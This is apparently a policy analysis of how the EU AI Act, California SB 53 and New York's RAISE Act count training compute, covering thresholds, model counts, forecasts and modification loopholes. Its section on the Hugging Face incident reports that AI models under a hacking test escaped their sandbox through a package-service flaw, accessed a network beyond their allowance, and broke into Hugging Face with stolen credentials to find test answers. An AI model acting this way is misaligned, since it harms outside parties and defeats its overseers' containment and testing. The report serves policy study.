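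The state laws explicitly count integer operations, but neither Recital 111 nor the annex mentions them. If developers did a large part of a training run with integer operations, its total could be lower under EU law than under the state laws.

In the table below, "probably" marks an interpretation based on a law's wording or purpose where the law does not address the item directly.

| Item | EU AI Act | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act |
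|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except the training of reward models and value functions | Counts; no mention of reward models |
| Producing synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | No mention; arguable either way |
| Producing synthetic data that is public | Does not count | No mention; arguable either way |
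| Abandoned run, parameters deleted | No mention; probably does not count | No mention; probably does not count |
| Run restarted from saved parameters | Counts | No mention; probably counts |
| Exploratory experiments | Do not count if they yield only lessons for humans | No mention; probably do not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Do not count if purely diagnostic | No mention; probably do not count |
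| Merged models | Training behind all the merged parameters counts | No mention; unclear |
| Low-precision operations | Count the same as others | No mention; probably count the same |
| Integer operations | No mention; the threshold covers floating-point operations | Count |
| Estimation method | Any method that meets the accuracy standard | No mention |
| Margin of error | 30 percent of the reported estimate | No mention |

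### Estimation methods and the margin of error

The Commission lets providers choose any estimation method, including the hardware and architecture methods, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If a provider changes the number of chips during a run, it can apply the hardware formula to each period and add the results. If it uses several types of chip, it can use a weighted average of their peak speeds.

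Either method may need adjusting to give the total that the guidelines ask for. Chip records include work that a provider may leave out, such as evaluations that ran on the same machines. They also include recomputed activations, which are intermediate results that chips often discard during the forward pass to save memory and calculate again later. The Commission does not require providers to count this repeated work. The architecture formula covers only the tokens that the model trained on, so a developer has to add the compute used to produce synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts separately.

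The 30 percent margin is a percentage of the figure the provider reports. An estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP meets the standard if the provider believes the true total lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, even though the top of that range is above the threshold. The Commission allows this because providers have to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run starts, when they may not know how much reinforcement learning or synthetic data they will use. If a provider later learns that the total has passed or will pass 10^25, it has to notify the Commission, even if its first estimate was below the threshold.

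The state laws allow no margin for error in estimating compute. A developer that honestly estimates 9.8 × 10^25 operations has still trained a frontier model if the true figure is 1.01 × 10^26. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both protect reasonable statements made in good faith, but only those about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages it or follows its own safety framework, so they do not protect a mistaken estimate of compute.

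### A worked example

Consider an invented model with the following compute:

| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Producing private synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Total with synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Total without synthetic data | 8.5 × 10^25 |

The developer's duties for this model depend on whether a court reads one sentence as counting synthetic data. If synthetic data counts, this is a frontier model in California and, once the RAISE Act takes effect, in New York. If it does not, the model is 15 percent below the threshold and is not a frontier model under either law.

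Whether discarded samples count could also decide the outcome. Assume that the model and the one that wrote its synthetic data each use 500 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, 2.0 × 10^25 operations would produce about 20 trillion tokens. Suppose the developer kept two trillion of them. A court might accept that synthetic data counts but include only the compute used to generate the tokens the developer kept. That would add 0.2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 8.7 × 10^25, still below the threshold. Under this approach, the total would pass 10^26 only if the developer kept more than three quarters of the tokens.

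None of this affects the model's position in the EU, where its pre-training compute alone is seven times the threshold. But a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have the same problem there. With 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning and 2.0 × 10^24 of synthetic data generation, its total would be above the threshold at 1.05 × 10^25 if synthetic data counts, and below it at 8.5 × 10^24 if it does not.

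Under the Commission's guidelines, the synthetic data counts towards this smaller model's total if it is private, and the provider has to notify the Commission. If the developer has published the data, the total is 8.5 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply, although the Commission could still designate the model. Publishing the data would change the model's legal position without changing how it was made or what it can do.

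The difference between the two totals is also smaller than the Commission's margin of error. If a provider reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total can be as high as 1.105 × 10^25 within that margin, which is more than the smaller model's full total. A provider that underestimated its synthetic data before training could honestly report the lower figure and meet the accuracy standard, until it found from its own records that the figure was wrong.

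### What matters most as post-training grows

Of the differences in the table, synthetic data is the most likely to change a model's legal status, because generating it can take a large share of compute and the EU has an explicit rule on it while the state laws have none. Abandoned runs can use just as much compute, but the EU and state laws probably treat them the same way. Merging matters only to developers that do it, and integer operations make little difference for now.

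The size of the synthetic-data problem depends on how much of a model's total compute goes into producing data, and public evidence on this is poor. The figures from Pistillo and colleagues (under 1 percent for fine-tuning) and Erben and colleagues (about 20 percent for R1) both describe models from before 2026. They also measure post-training compute, which differs from data-production compute because it includes reinforcement learning, which counts under all three laws, and because developers can also use synthetic data in pre-training.

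The uncertainty matters only for models whose full total lies between 10^26 and 10^26 / (1 − s) operations, where s is the share of that total used to produce synthetic data. The upper end of the range is about 1.05 × 10^26 if the share is 5 percent, 1.25 × 10^26 if it is 20 percent, and 2 × 10^26 if it is 50 percent.

If the largest developers' training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they would on average pass through the 20 percent range in about seven weeks and the 50 percent range in about five months. The ambiguity lasts longer for a company that trains several generations of models near 10^26 operations, whether because of its budget or to stay below the threshold.

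As reinforcement learning grows, the classification of its compute matters more, though the growth does not itself widen the gap between the laws. By the same per-token figures, a developer that trained on every attempt its model generated would use about a quarter of its reinforcement-learning compute to generate them. If it trained on one attempt in ten, generation would take about three quarters. Such a developer could remove most of its reinforcement-learning compute from the US total if it persuaded a court that the attempts are synthetic data and that synthetic data does not count.

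Outside estimates are also becoming less useful for judging whether a model near a threshold exceeds it, because most cover only the final pre-training run. For the larger invented model, such an estimate would be 7.0 × 10^25 operations. That is well below the US threshold, even if the developer's records showed a total of 1.05 × 10^26, which is above it.

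## Which models are covered by one regime but not the other?

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but outside the definition of a frontier model in California and New York. Epoch AI estimates that 21 of the models known by mid-2025 are in that range, and developers have almost certainly trained more since. They come from American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, but also from France, China and Saudi Arabia. Conversely, US law may cover a very large model that EU law does not, if its developer uses it only internally or does not offer it in Europe.

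### How many models have passed each threshold?

To build its list, Epoch AI searched recent releases from companies with enough chips for very large training runs, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It found 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it thinks took less but could not confidently rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is almost certainly higher now.

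Epoch AI has a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models. Two of those are above 10^26: Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Two models from the start-up Inflection are at exactly 1.0 × 10^25, and the EU presumption applies only above that figure. The other 21 are between the thresholds. The eight models without an estimate include OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and three video generators. Epoch AI lists them because their performance and their developers' resources suggest that they were trained with more than 10^25 operations.

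Epoch AI marks only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. Where a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI can calculate training compute with the hardware or architecture method. Otherwise it usually infers the total from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then estimates the new model's compute from its score. It uses the median of these estimates. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

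An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the benchmark method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, and if that is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true total is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the US threshold. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it could also be on either side of the US threshold. Grok 3 is the only model on the list that is clearly above it.

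As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 make three models above 10^26, which matches the number CSIS reported from Epoch AI's data in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also put the number at "only a few" in October 2025, but its examples included recent OpenAI models, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has no OpenAI model with an estimate above 10^26. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without training-compute totals from OpenAI.

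### Named models between the thresholds

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for ten of the 21 models.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 | High |
| Mistral Large | Mistral, France | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia, US | 1.8 × 10^25 | High |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
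| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | High |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu, China | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 3.8 × 10^25 | High |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic, US | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, US | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low |

Mistral, a European company, has two models above the EU threshold if the estimates are right, but neither makes it a frontier developer under California law. The training-compute estimate for Mistral Large is based on a reported training cost and a cloud provider's prices. If that estimate is 10 percent too high, the model is not above the EU threshold.

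Some models in this range have open weights, so anyone can download their parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is the best-known example. Epoch AI counts it once, although many companies have fine-tuned it.

The Chinese companies best known for open-weight models, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not among the 33. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that SB 53's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models. US government testers had found those models far more vulnerable than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a model working for someone else, and to jailbreaking, which bypasses a model's safety restrictions. Based on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the EU presumption would not cover them either, though the Commission could still designate them.

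Chip supply gives a rough idea of where the next Chinese models might fall. In July 2026 the newsletter Transformer reported leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Liang told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. If each chip ran at a third of the speed of an Nvidia H100, an illustrative assumption, 16,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 116 days, and 200,000 would perform about 2.7 × 10^26. DeepSeek's next model would then fall between the thresholds with 16,000 chips and above both with 200,000.

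Domestic chip supply does not limit every Chinese developer. Transformer also reported that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. According to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, the chips were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Such access makes it harder to estimate a model's compute from Chinese chip production.

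### Forecasts to 2028

The number of models between the two thresholds has been growing. According to Kumar and Manning (2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two were above 10^26. They forecast how many would pass each threshold by the end of 2028 by dividing the total compute available for AI among models of different sizes.

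They assumed that compute for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They assumed that the largest run each year would use between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute, roughly the range seen in the past.

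To divide up the rest of the compute, Kumar and Manning used a pattern in Epoch AI's data from 2017 to 2023: models in each tenfold size range used about ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run therefore take about 90 percent of all training compute. In 2023, for example, the recorded total was 1.35 × 10^26 operations, and the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25. Models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 took about 1.2 × 10^26. For future years, the forecast draws models at random from each size range until the compute assigned to that range is used up. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times and reported the median and a 90 percent interval.

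| End of year | Above 10^25, median (90% interval) | Above 10^26, median (90% interval) | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 38 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 53 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 70 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 84 |

The number of models between the thresholds keeps rising in this forecast, but their share of all models above 10^25 falls. The median count above 10^26 is 16 percent of the count above 10^25 at the end of 2025 and 49 percent at the end of 2028, when about half of the models under the EU presumption would also be above the US threshold. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at about 14 to 16 a year.

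Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within their 90 percent intervals. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their estimate for 2024 is a somewhat better test because they left that year out of the fitting. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI had found 24. But they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value, which made the task easier.

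Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its median for 2030 was 235. It counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a further-trained version of V3, as one model. Its median for the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so the agreement adds little confidence.

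The known number of models above 10^26 operations is so far well below both forecasts. Three were known in May 2026, which matches the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Reaching the bottom of their interval for the end of 2026 would take nine more models by then.

Developers' secrecy may explain part of the shortfall. Epoch AI can only count models it knows about and can estimate, and companies have become less willing to publish details. Training runs may also have grown more slowly than the forecasts assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies invested heavily in more efficient algorithms, and that Grok 4, pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, was not rated markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If a larger run brings little advantage, companies have less reason to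 pay for one.

Neither forecast shows how many models have legal duties. Kumar and Manning note that models offered only in China would be outside EU and US rules, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. The AI Act's duties may also not apply yet to models placed on the market before August 2025, a group that includes every released model on Epoch AI's list. However, the forecast leaves out companies that modify an existing model, which could acquire duties of their own.

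### What is known about the newest models?

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He gave no total for any model and did not explain how he counted. By his own account in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish leads much of Anthropic's safety work, so he is in a position to know. He is not neutral, because Anthropic was then arguing for a federal threshold of 10^25 and his statement supports the case that 10^26 is too high.

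*David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at about 10^27 operations while objecting that a 10^25 threshold would burden small developers. The article names no models and gives no source for the number.

The two claims are compatible, because Sacks was talking about the leading models and McCandlish about most of one company's releases. A company can train one very large model and sell several smaller ones. Epoch AI's highest known estimate, 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, is between the two claims. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 3 in February 2025, they would have reached nearly 8 × 10^27 by November 2026. Sacks's figure is lower than that trend predicts and therefore plausible, but no public estimate confirms it for a particular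 model.

McCandlish's statement is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. One would expect later models to use more compute. Epoch AI may have overestimated Opus 4's compute, Anthropic may have found ways to train with less, or McCandlish may have left out some of the compute that Epoch AI tried to include. The estimate is uncertain enough to allow any of these explanations.

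Outside guesses differ. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were probably sized for 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. The post does not establish how much compute either company actually used.

The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* quizzes models about events on particular dates to see where their knowledge fades. Its author speculates that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards comes from one pre-training run, whose data ended in about December 2025. If so, the run's compute would count in full towards every model that Anthropic developed directly from it, so a run above 10^26 would put all of them above. McCandlish's claim that most of the year's models are below 10^26 would then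 require the shared run to be below too, unless many of the releases were smaller models that Anthropic trained separately on a larger model's outputs.

If McCandlish left out the compute used to produce synthetic data, as the narrower reading of SB 53 allows, some models he placed under 10^26 could be above it by the EU's method.

Outsiders have little chance of checking a model's training compute. When the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's pace of development in November 2026, Anthropic redacted much of the published report. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The same reasons for redaction would apply to exact training compute figures.

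If McCandlish is right, the models between the thresholds include current products of Anthropic, a leading developer, as well as those of companies trying to catch up. This has a limited effect on Anthropic's duties in California, because a single frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But California requires a transparency report only when the company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, so a Claude model below 10^26 doesn't need a report, even though the EU's heavier duties apply to it if its total training compute is above 10^25.

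### Above 10^26: low revenue, internal use and no EU release

A model trained with more than 10^26 operations and sold in both the EU and California meets both compute thresholds, but its developer may have very different duties in each, because the EU has no revenue test. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would have the same EU duties as Google, but California would not require it to have a risk framework and could not fine it.

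It is hard to name a real company in this position. The models that Epoch AI places above 10^26 come from xAI and Anthropic, and xAI's status depends on the revenue of its affiliates as well as its own. But Inflection was a young company when it trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, a fifth of the estimated compute of that year's largest model. A well-funded start-up could use a similar fraction of the compute of today's largest runs.

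Timing adds to the gap, because SB 53's revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it released its frontier model early in 2027.

A model used only by its developer may be covered by California's law but not by the AI Act. California's law applies to unreleased frontier models through the summaries of internal-use risk that large frontier developers send to the state. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests, so the public may not learn about the risks. The AI Act's duties for models depend on placing a model on the market, so it is much less clear that they apply to a model used only internally, or to one sold in the United States but withheld from Europe.

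Some models fall under neither regime until their developers release them. When Epoch AI compiled its list, Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, and the preliminary estimate of its training compute was 5.2 × 10^25 operations. That is below California's 10^26 threshold, so internal use would not make it a frontier model there. In the EU, the duties would depend on whether Meta offered the model there.

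### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without the company's authorisation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

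OpenAI said the models then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They got in partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its evaluation. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released.

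KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. The incident could fall outside the law either because the models used too little training compute or because the law doesn't cover what happened.

A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 must involve a frontier model, which means one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an attack by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would not count, however much harm it did. It is unknown whether the models involved here were below that threshold. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute even of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3. The Carnegie Endowment thought that some OpenAI models were already above 10^26 in 2025, so at least the unreleased model probably was too.

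The type of incident is a much clearer obstacle. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the definition of an incident includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls.

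No one is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face attack. An autonomous cyberattack can fall under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but this one did not cause harm on the scale the definition requires.

The provision on deception is the most open to argument. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deceptive behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and did not intend the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply. But the state would still have to show that exploiting a flaw in the package service amounted to deceiving OpenAI, when many people would call it a break-in rather than a deception. It would also have to show that the exploit demonstrated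 a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Even if both models had used 5 × 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had a strong argument that it did not need to report the attack. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have changed this, so the incident is evidence against the law's definition of a reportable incident but provides very little evidence about where the compute threshold should be. The state could still have learned of the risk from OpenAI's summaries of its internal-use assessments, but these would normally arrive every three months and need not describe each incident.

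In November 2026 California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report Governor Newsom had commissioned from experts and state agencies. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations include power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, mandatory independent testing, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The experts also recommended wider incident reporting, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The announcement's main proposals do not include a new compute threshold, but it calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow",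 which, read literally, would include companies whose models fall below 10^26 operations. In the same week, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also treats the two issues separately, listing which companies the law should cover as one design choice and how to handle information about incidents as another. It concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

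The EU's rules might have required a report. The Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. This would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if it was on the EU market and trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is likely for a leading OpenAI model. Both models took part in the same attack, but the unreleased one is a harder case because OpenAI had not yet placed it on the market.

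## Can training be divided among stages or companies to stay under a line?

A developer working alone cannot get under either threshold by dividing its training, because the EU and the states both add the parts together. Dividing the work between independent companies can change the result. In the EU, a company that builds on another firm's model usually has no duties as a model provider unless it adds more than a third as much compute as the original training used. California sets no such fraction, and SB 53 is unclear on whether the second company must count the first company's compute.

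### One developer, or several working together

Suppose a developer trains one model in two data centres, with 6 × 10^24 operations in each. Both sites update the same parameters, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the EU presumption applies. Spreading the work over time doesn't avoid the thresholds either, because the European Commission treats pre-training and everything the provider does afterwards as stages of one model, and SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run.

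Under the Commission's guidelines, work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf also belongs to the same model. When a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider. If it is unclear whether the original provider or a customer has modified a model, for example when the customer fine-tunes it through the provider's online service, the Commission considers who controls the parameters, among other factors.

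SB 53 has no matching rule for partners. It defines a frontier developer as "a person" who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If two unrelated firms each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to a joint run, the model exceeds 10^26, but each firm could argue that it used only 6 × 10^25. The vetoed SB 1047 defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", but SB 53's definitions omit this. SB 53 combines affiliated companies only for the revenue test. A court could still treat the partners as joint developers, and SB 53's instruction to interpret it liberally would support that.

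### The EU's one-third rule

The harder case is a company that independently trains another firm's finished model further. The AI Act's recitals allow for a modified model to count as a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that modified it becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

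The Commission chose a fraction because modifying a model usually means training it on more data, and training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, light changes to large models could count while heavy changes to small ones did not.

A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties, because the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would alter the risk.

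Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company obtains the parameters and adds 1.5 × 10^25. The second company does not become a provider of the model, because it added less than a third of the original compute (3 × 10^25). It may still have separate duties for any AI system it builds with the model. The first company already has the EU's heaviest duties, because its model used nine times the threshold compute. But its risk assessment covers the model it released, and the second company's version may behave differently.

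If the second company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the first one used, the guidelines replace the original compute with a legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

In the example, the second company's 1.5 × 10^25 operations are half the ordinary limit but more than four times the fallback limit. It has no provider duties if it can show that the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations, but it has all of them if it doesn't know the figure. The first company can therefore decide its customer's legal position by disclosing or withholding that figure. An inaccurate estimate could also change the result. If the original really took 4 × 10^25 operations, the ordinary limit of one third would be 1.3 × 10^25, and the second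 company would be a provider.

The rule leaves a narrow gap around the EU threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, slightly less than a third, the cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25. That exceeds the threshold, but the first company's model is below it and the second company is not a provider. This can happen only if the original model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations, because adding a third to anything smaller does not reach 10^25.

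A chain of modifiers could widen the gap. Suppose a second company adds 1.9 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 6 × 10^24, and a third company adds another 2.6 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The third company's addition is just under a third of the compute used for the version it received, but about 43% of the compute used for the first version. The guidelines do not specify which version counts as "the original model".

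The Commission has some room to deal with such cases because it can designate a model below the threshold. It also calls the one-third figure only an "indicative criterion", so a smaller modification that greatly changed a model's capabilities could still make someone a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third.

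### California's "preceding foundation model" clause

In California, the first company in the example is not a frontier developer, because 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold. The second company's position depends on a clause in SB 53 about modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The compute for those modifications is added to the compute for "the original training run".

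On a broad reading, any company may have trained the preceding model, because the clause refers to "a" preceding model and does not limit who carried out the original run. The second company's model then has a total of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model and the second company a frontier developer.

The narrow reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which requires "the person" to have used enough compute, and the second company used only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A supporter of the broad reading would answer that the same definition refers back to the compute clause, which includes the original run. The words "preceding foundation model" don't settle the question, because the legislature would have needed them under either reading to cover companies that build new models from their own older ones.

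| | First company: 9 × 10^25 | Second company: adds 1.5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | Systemic-risk duties | No duties as a model provider |
| EU, original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California, broad reading | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| California, narrow reading | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

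On the narrow reading, a model above 10^26 can exist without any frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or tell the state about an incident. On the broad reading, anybody who fine-tunes an open-weight model that is already above 10^26 might become a frontier developer, even if the extra training takes an afternoon on one machine. That would conflict with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies. The only limit in the text is that modifications must be "material", which the law does not quantify.

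Commentators have not resolved this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative, covering both initial training and later modifications, but does not distinguish the case where one company trains the model and another modifies it. *More on SB 53* raises the question of whether the original developer must update its transparency report after an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its frontier model. The original developer may not know about the change, and if the weights are open, the modifier may be anonymous. The law places the duty on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, which suggests that the modifier is responsible, but only if it is a frontier developer. That depends on the same two readings.

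New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same compute clause, so the dispute will probably arise there too. California's Department of Technology could propose a solution, since its yearly recommendations must cover the definition of "frontier developer," according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

### Numerical limits for fine-tuning

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of the new model, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent "covered model derivatives", which included copies with less fine-tuning, from posing unreasonable risks.

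For an original model of 10^26 operations, the bill's limit was 30 percent, close to the Commission's one-third. For a model of 5 × 10^26, it was only 6 percent, so the bill would have covered lighter modifications of the largest models than the EU does. But the clause applied only if the original model was already covered. The first company's model in the example is below 10^26, so the clause would have missed the second company. Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 has no equivalent numerical limit.

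Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed counting fine-tuning towards the US threshold if it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute, to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call "disguised model retraining". The proposal was for Biden's executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, but a state could adopt the same limit.

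The 15 percent comes from published data on how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. In those data, the error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos judged that an improvement has to reach about 2 percent to stand out from random variation. The compute must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which is an increase of 14.4 percent. They rounded it up to 15.

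The second company in the example adds 16.7 percent, so its fine-tuning would count and the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. The proposal's weakness is that the calculation describes additional general pre-training, whereas fine-tuning on carefully chosen data can achieve more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

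### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from examples worked out by a "teacher" model, usually a larger one, so it can reach a given level of performance with less training. Pistillo and Villalobos report an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. They base their proposals on a saving of up to tenfold, though some of the evidence for that figure concerns how much smaller the student was than its teacher, rather than how much compute was saved.

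Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act did not address distillation, but the Commission's later guidelines do. A provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher model, but it must count the compute used to generate data with the teacher if that data stays private.

Suppose a developer has an unreleased teacher that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 500 billion parameters per token. The teacher generates two trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a student on those tokens and other text takes another 6 × 10^24. The student's EU total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, even though its abilities partly come from a model at 20 times the threshold. If the developer had the teacher generate 20 trillion tokens and discarded nine tenths of them, generation alone would take 2 × 10^25 operations and put the student above the threshold.

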